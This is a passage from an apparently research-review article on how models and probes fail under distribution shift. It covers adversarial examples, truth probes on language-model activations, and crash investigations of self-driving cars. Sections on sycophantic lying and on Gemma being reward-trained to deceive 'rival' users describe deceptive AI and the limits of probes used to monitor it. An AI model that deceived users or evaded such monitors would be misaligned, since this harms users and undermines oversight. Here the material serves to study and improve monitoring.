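This account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Another critic, Goh, found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. People can sometimes pick up on the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses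 an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

### Features that share dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns networks use but not how networks store them. Research from 2025 traces part of the vulnerability to storage. Networks often represent more features than an activation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the activation gives

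$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. Suppose 200 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05. An ordinary input that activates four of them at full strength adds 0.2 to the reading. An unnatural input that activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 1.0, as much as feature $j$ itself would at full strength.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to fool when their features share dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them, which increased sharing, and generally became easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples made the networks harder to fool and reduced sharing. For ResNet18, an image network, they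 could test only whether making it harder to fool reduces sharing, and they had to measure sharing indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. It rebuilt activations more accurately for networks that were harder to fool, which they interpret as a sign of less sharing. They can't say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from sharing.

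Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial classification task to control how much features had to share a network's dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded. Their results also suggest why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When inputs varied independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples carried over. Strong correlations among the inputs made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% carried over.

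The pattern also appeared in image transformers, most clearly under extreme compression. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an adversarial change affected unrelated classes, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 in ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that sharing dimensions is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is always the cause.

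A network can be vulnerable both because of the patterns it uses and because of how it stores them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two in a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After training on adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so fewer features shared the space. But Elimadi made the weak features 30 times smaller than the strong ones and treated them as non-robust by definition. The network also had no labels to predict, so the experiment doesn't test whether it dropped features that were useful for classification.

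### Irrelevant details in language

Text also contains misleading cues. In tasks like MultiNLI, sentence pairs in which one implies the other often share many words, so a model can do well by treating shared words as a sign of implication. That rule fails on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which contain the same words but don't imply each other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined such rules.

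Newer work tests whether misleading details affect a model's confidence even when its answer is right. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differ only in one detail, and a computer algebra program verified that this detail can't affect the answer. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer was about 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest.

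The researchers call a model sensitive to a set if changing the detail reduces the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B to 32. The largest effects came from numbers close to the answer, such as an irrelevant torque of 6.9 newton-metres beside a correct answer of 6.928. The measure takes the largest of three possible drops, so random fluctuations also push it upwards. Unlike the makers of Waterbirds, the researchers didn't control the training data, so they can't tell whether the models learned these dependencies from misleading patterns in it.

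Switching off four attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, removed the effect in 20 sets to which Qwen was strongly sensitive. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing, and accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. On average, the intervention overcorrected, leaving Qwen more confident with the distracting number than without it. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama.

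A linear probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt predicted which sets Qwen was sensitive to, with an AUROC of 0.760. A simpler detector based on the spread of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the test sets also resembled sets in the probe's training data. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics from training, the AUROC was 0.750, but they couldn't statistically distinguish this from the result with shuffled labels. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the probe works on areas of physics it wasn't trained on.

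## When probes for truth meet new data

A probe is a classifier trained on examples, so what a researcher infers from it about a model can fail in the same ways as the model's own inferences. Much-studied examples are probes that predict truth from a language model's activations. Some predict whether a statement the model is given, such as "The city of Paris is in France", is true. Others predict whether an answer the model has written is correct. If the activations reflect the truth even when the output is false, such a probe could expose the falsehood without anyone checking the facts, but only if it stays accurate on statements unlike those it was trained on.

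### A direction for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a language model true and false statements on several topics, saved its activations at one layer, and used them to train a small network that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Without using labels, Burns and colleagues (2023) took pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searched for a direction along which the activations of each pair lie far apart.

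Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first used activation patching to find where to look. They asked LLaMA-2 models whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, the activations that moved the answer towards "true" were at the end of the sentence, including its full stop. Their probe reads the activation there. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, the probe is

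$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the activation for a new statement. This difference-of-means probe involves no fitting beyond the two averages.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the difference of means differs from logistic regression. Suppose truth adds $t(1, 0)$ to the activation, with $t = 1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and an unrelated feature adds $f(0.6, 0.8)$, with $f$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activations. Logistic regression tends towards the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, because there the unrelated feature cancels and the reading is exactly $0.8t$. This direction separates true from false statements more cleanly as long as $f$ stays where it was in training, but adding it to an activation changes the unrelated feature as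 well as truth. Marks and Tegmark found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, but intervening along the difference of means had more effect on the model's outputs. For test data from the same source as the training data, they multiply the difference of means, $\theta$, by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which corrects for features like $f$.

A probe could also score well by detecting likely text instead of true text. Marks and Tegmark found that, for statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them. When they inserted "not" into the same statements, the correlation fell to −0.63, because "France" remains the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

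### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, did not generalise to negated ones. True affirmative statements pair things that are closely associated, such as Paris and France, so a probe can succeed by detecting that association. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the association is just as close, but the statement is false. Relying on the association is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the background in the bird photographs.

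Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separated the two signals. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and the other way in negated ones. Ordinary least squares finds both.

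The equation explains the failure. With affirmative statements only, $p$ is always 1, and the difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements the true and false averages differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe along $t_G + t_P$ therefore separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally strong, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Adding negated statements to the training data lets the regression distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$, which adding more affirmative statements would not do.

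In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier using the two directions was 94% accurate, both on factual statements and on lies that the model told in realistic scenarios. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models.

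The earlier study examined only layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested every layer of a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The strengths of the two directions change accordingly. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. The paper concludes that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. The repair still works, but a researcher who probes a later layer may not need it.

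### Statements that take several steps to check

Poulis and colleagues built a series of tasks in which checking a statement takes progressively more work. The simplest factual statements are about one city, such as "Paris is in France", and require only recall. Later tasks use negations, then pairs of cities, then counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations. For example, "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has three.

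Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for one or two cities, but for counts over five cities the AUROC was 0.82 at layer 25. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, probably because "exactly 2" of two cities can be verified by checking both, without counting. In arithmetic, truth was easy to read with one operation and harder with each operation added, up to three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

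The probes may fail partly because the models can't judge the harder statements themselves. Poulis and colleagues did not check how often the models could do so correctly. If a model hasn't worked out a three-step sum by the full stop, a probe can't read there whether the statement is true. They argue that this can't explain why probes fail to transfer to the five-cities task, since a probe trained on that task does reasonably well. The harder statements are also longer, and the probes read only the last token, so the information could be in other tokens.

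The prompt also affects how well probes work. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on some tasks and layers when tested with it. Including it in both training and testing helped some probes transfer. Those trained on two-operation arithmetic then reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities.

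### General and specific directions together

These results could mean that models have no general representation of truth, or that they have one but probes trained on narrow data miss it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models contain truth directions ranging from domain-specific to fully general, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

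Researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but not on sycophantic lying. To test this, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its original one. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this test.

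The probes did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, a true statement counts as the lie because it is not what the user expects. With the labels reversed, a probe that still detected truth would score close to 0, so the score is hard to interpret as a simple failure.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists, but the same result could occur without one. If the model represented factual truth along one direction and sycophancy along another at right angles to it, the sum of the two would separate both datasets. The joint probe was also trained on examples from every domain in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

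Removing directions from the activations gives more direct evidence that at least some of the information about truth is specific to a domain. After the researchers projected out four general directions, probes could still read truth in the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy in other domains fell towards chance. Pushing activations along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse, so it is doubtful whether the model uses the general direction at all.

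To predict which probes would transfer, they compared pairs of probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure predicted the AUROC on new domains with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the directions. The high figure is less surprising once one notices that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on the test domain and works there, a probe whose scores rise and fall with B's must work too. Using the formula to forecast transfer therefore requires a good probe for the new domain, and with it the labels that a forecast would be meant to save.

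Post-training seems to make probes for ordinary truth worse at detecting sycophantic lying. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 in the 8-billion chat version and 0.62 in the 70-billion one.

### Medical questions in other words and from other exams

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the writing style, the subject and the way people wrote the wrong answers have usually all changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to change them separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and with a wrong one. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain words,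 a clinician's abbreviated notes, and internet slang. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on questions left out of training.

| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Medical specialties left out of training | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam collection | 0.12 |
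| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The probes' average AUROC was only 0.775 before any change, so the last drop leaves them at 0.52 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA made almost no difference (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals). Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the cause is how the exam's questions were constructed, most plausibly how tempting the wrong answers are, though they did not measure this.

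The comparison with writing style is closer than it looks in the table. For each style, the researchers reported the layer that did best on that style's test questions, while for the other exams they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop for style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. The drop on MedMCQA was larger than the drop for style under every rule, but the drop on MMLU-medical was not clearly larger.

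Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the loss on the unfamiliar ones. Even then, users could not treat the probes' scores as reliable probabilities. The original probes' expected calibration error averaged 0.341, and a standard correction reduced it only to 0.135. For the two larger models, the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct ranked answers about as well as the probe did.

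Probes for properties unrelated to truth also do worse on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested probes that graded language learners' proficiency from their essays. The probes' average agreement with human ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.379 when the essays came from a collection left out of training.

### Long answers

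In practice, people want to know whether the answer that a model has just written is right. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes for this purpose, all with the same number of examples, and moved the training data further and further from the test data. They measured how well a probe's scores sort answers. If one discards answers from the least to the most trusted and tracks how correct the remaining ones are, the area under that curve is $A$, and the score is

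$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and a small network that reads its middle layer, a design derived from Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The short answers are responses to quiz-like questions, and the long ones are summaries of news articles and answers about medical research.

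| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer outperformed this probe whenever the probe had been trained on a different dataset. Using that probability requires no training data, so it avoids any mismatch between training and test data. For long answers, the probability was useless, and so was the probe unless it had been trained on the same dataset it was tested on.

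Linear probes fitted separately to each dataset still did well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two must differ from one dataset to the next. Correcting for this requires labelled examples from the new setting, as does retraining the last layer on Waterbirds.

Several probe design choices mattered much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. On short answers, a last-layer probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.54, compared with 0.63 for a middle-layer probe. After training on several datasets for a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. Averaging activations over the whole answer scored about the same as reading only the last token on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but clearly better on unfamiliar data (0.27 and 0.20). A developer who tests a probe only on held-out examples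 from its own dataset would have little reason to choose the more robust design.

For long answers, the result also depends on how correctness is measured. Stacey and colleagues mainly used an automatic score of factual consistency with a reference text. When another language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe scored 0.33 on familiar data and between 0.08 and 0.14 on shifted data, so a little of its performance carried over. Probes trained on the language model's verdicts scored −0.08 even on their own dataset when evaluated with the consistency score. The two measures evidently mark different long answers as correct, and the quality of these labels limits how good a probe can be.

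### Autoencoders, longer inputs and successor models

Two results from 2025 cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a remedy. The hope was that if one of their learned features stood for truth itself, a probe built on it might ignore everything peculiar to a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes under several difficult conditions, including covariate shift, and found no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that probes on autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes at recognising harmful requests from unfamiliar sources.

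A change in input length is another kind of shift. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring probes trained on short prompts lose accuracy on much longer inputs.

Replacing the model did less damage in one set of tests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models derived from them. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Tsatsos also cites work that applied autoencoders trained on a base model to its chat version. This worked almost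 as well as using a purpose-built autoencoder for Mistral-7B, but reconstructed activations poorly for a small Gemma model.

### When "true" and "expected" have the same label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can cause a truth probe that is perfect on honest answers to score far below 0.5 on a model trained to deceive. Such a low score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

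In Jayabahu's game, a system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the false one.

| User | Flag | True value | Answer the game calls for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

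A researcher who wants clean examples of honesty would train the probe on the ally conversations, where the last two columns are identical. Training a probe to predict the true value is then the same calculation as training one to predict the expected answer, and it produces the same weights. No number of held-out ally conversations can show which of the two the probe reads, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

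On the rival conversations, the labels for the expected answer are the reverse of the labels for the true value. So if the probe's AUROC for the true value is $a$, its AUROC for the expected answer is $1 - a$. An AUROC near 0 for the true value therefore means that the probe predicts the expected answer almost perfectly.

The remedy is to include conversations in which the two labels differ in the probe's training data. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. Each prompt assigned random letters to 0 and 1, so that a probe couldn't succeed by reading the letter the model was about to write. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value could be read from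 them.

The reasoning is the same as for Bürger's equation, with the kind of user replacing the word "not". Jayabahu compares the expected answer to the polarity-sensitive direction, and rival conversations to negated statements. No linear combination of the expected answer and the kind of user gives the true value for all four rows of the table, so the mixed probe must rely on something else in the activations.

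Because of aliasing, a given probe could follow either of the two. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same value whatever the flag was, probes trained on ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value. Jayabahu also tested one unchanged copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained once with a reference wording and then kept fixed, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on rivals for all 14. When a new probe was trained on the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would look as if some wordings had made the model conceal the truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

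Earlier studies reported AUROCs of about 0.37 for truth or deception probes after reward training and under prompts that call for deception. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 0.5 can't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. Jayabahu did not repeat the earlier studies and doesn't claim that aliasing caused their low scores.

The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so part of their advantage could come from the extra data. The probe may also have only detected a copy of the flag's value, which appears in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that the model computed the value rather than copied it. However, none of the models reliably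 deceived rivals in that version.

The results also do not show that the model uses the information the mixed probe detects. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction changed at most 2 of 1,000 false answers to true ones. The remedy depends on labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which someone may not have if they are monitoring a model that has not yet been caught doing so.

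## Failures in vehicles, hospitals and software agents

Developers often get labelled examples of a system's failures only after it has done harm. Investigators then use logs and recordings to work out what the sensors detected and what the system inferred. Unlike the experimenters who varied birds and backgrounds, they can't rerun the accident with one detail changed, so they learn much more about what happened than about why.

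### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash.

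The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor faults, the road was dry and lit, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

To predict where an object would go, the software combined a goal, which depended on the object's label, with the object's earlier positions. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An object with the label "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. That matters because a velocity estimated from positions needs at least two of them:

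$$v \approx \frac{x_t - x_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

After each new label, the software had only one position it could use. The table shows the result.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
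| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the lanes towards the path of Uber's car. The sensors kept supplying her position, but engineers had written a rule that discarded her earlier positions whenever the software changed her label. Continuous tracking would have shown her sideways movement even if the software had labelled her a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes. In vision-language models that encode a fact without using it, the loss happens in trained weights rather than through a rule written by engineers.

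She crossed in an unusual place, where there was no crosswalk, and the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. The NTSB concluded that the design didn't account for jaywalking.

The late prediction left too little room to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From the car's speed of about 20 metres per second, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the label "bicycle" first appeared, and about 22 metres away when the software first predicted a collision. Ignoring any processing delay, the car could have stopped within those limits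 if the software had made a correct prediction at the earlier moment.

At 22 metres, the software classed the situation as an emergency but delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since it wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB names the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB lists Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

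Volvo and Uber each estimated what other software would have done. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both estimates are plausible, but each company was assessing its own product, and Uber revised its software knowing which case it had to handle.

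The earlier safety record gave little warning. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. Estimating how often the software mishandled people crossing away from crosswalks would also require knowing how many such people the cars had safely passed, which a list of crashes doesn't show.

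### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. The Cruise car slowed slightly just before hitting her.

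A GM Cruise robotaxi struck a woman, who fell with most of her body, apart from her legs, outside the lidar's view, as Carrier Management (2024) reports. The car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and instead of staying where it was, the car set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

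When the car had to classify the collision, its lidar covered little of the person it had hit. But it had been tracking someone directly in front of it a second earlier, so it had enough information to infer that the person was still there. Because it wrongly classified the impact as a minor side collision, it pulled over, which is a sensible response to such a collision but injured the person again. Video models also have to infer the presence of a hidden object in tests where a ball rolls behind a screen. In both cases the object was visible earlier, whereas recent observations would not reveal a stop sign that had been behind a lorry all along.

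Exponent concluded that the car couldn't have predicted the first collision but could have made an emergency stop in place afterwards. The alternative outcome is clearer than in Tempe because stopping required no new ability. It is harder to determine why the software classified the impact as a "side collision". Koopman (2024), an analysis of the accident based on the published investigation, notes that the public version of Exponent's report is redacted, and the investigators were hired by Cruise. Cruise's openness was also in dispute. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits partly because, according to the department, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise repeats that accusation in its statement about the investigation.

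### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, must also infer whether its view of the road is good enough. The driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect when conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras' view. If glare hides the car ahead, safety depends on warning the driver early.

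The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

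NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) limits the term "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as fog, airborne dust or light shining into the camera. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The letter suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene. Although many drivers have seen the same glare as the cameras, they can't see how it affects the software.

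Tesla started work on an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. The update apparently would not have changed the other six. In 2025, Tesla said publicly that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. When the agency published its findings, it didn't know when Tesla had deployed this method or in which cars.

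On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to Just Auto, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, and six more crashes may be related. In July the agency asked Tesla for test results in fog, smoke and glare, and for the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver being alerted. It also asked for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those about that document and the individual crashes. The agency has not yet established that the system has a defect.

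Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how far FSD drove in poor visibility. To take two hypothetical distances, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, and one per 111 million if it had driven a billion. A fair judgement would also need the crash rate of ordinary drivers in the same fog or glare. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but wouldn't show how much of the driving took place in poor visibility.

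The number of crashes is also uncertain. The agency believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter about Tesla's safety data that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so some of the worst crashes may be missing.

The cause of a crash can remain unclear even when the crash is well documented. In October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* says that the visibility inquiry was still under way, and that investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. If FSD was active, the fault could lie in detecting the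 obstacles, planning around them or monitoring the driver, and footage of the impact can't show which.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Besides a patient's lungs, a chest X-ray can show markers that staff placed in the picture, the patient's posture, and traces of the machine and its settings. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, tested whether such details could mislead a neural network. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana.

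The hospitals differed greatly in how often an image had the label "pneumonia". The rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A classifier that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image would therefore look quite good. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that do, its AUROC is

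$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

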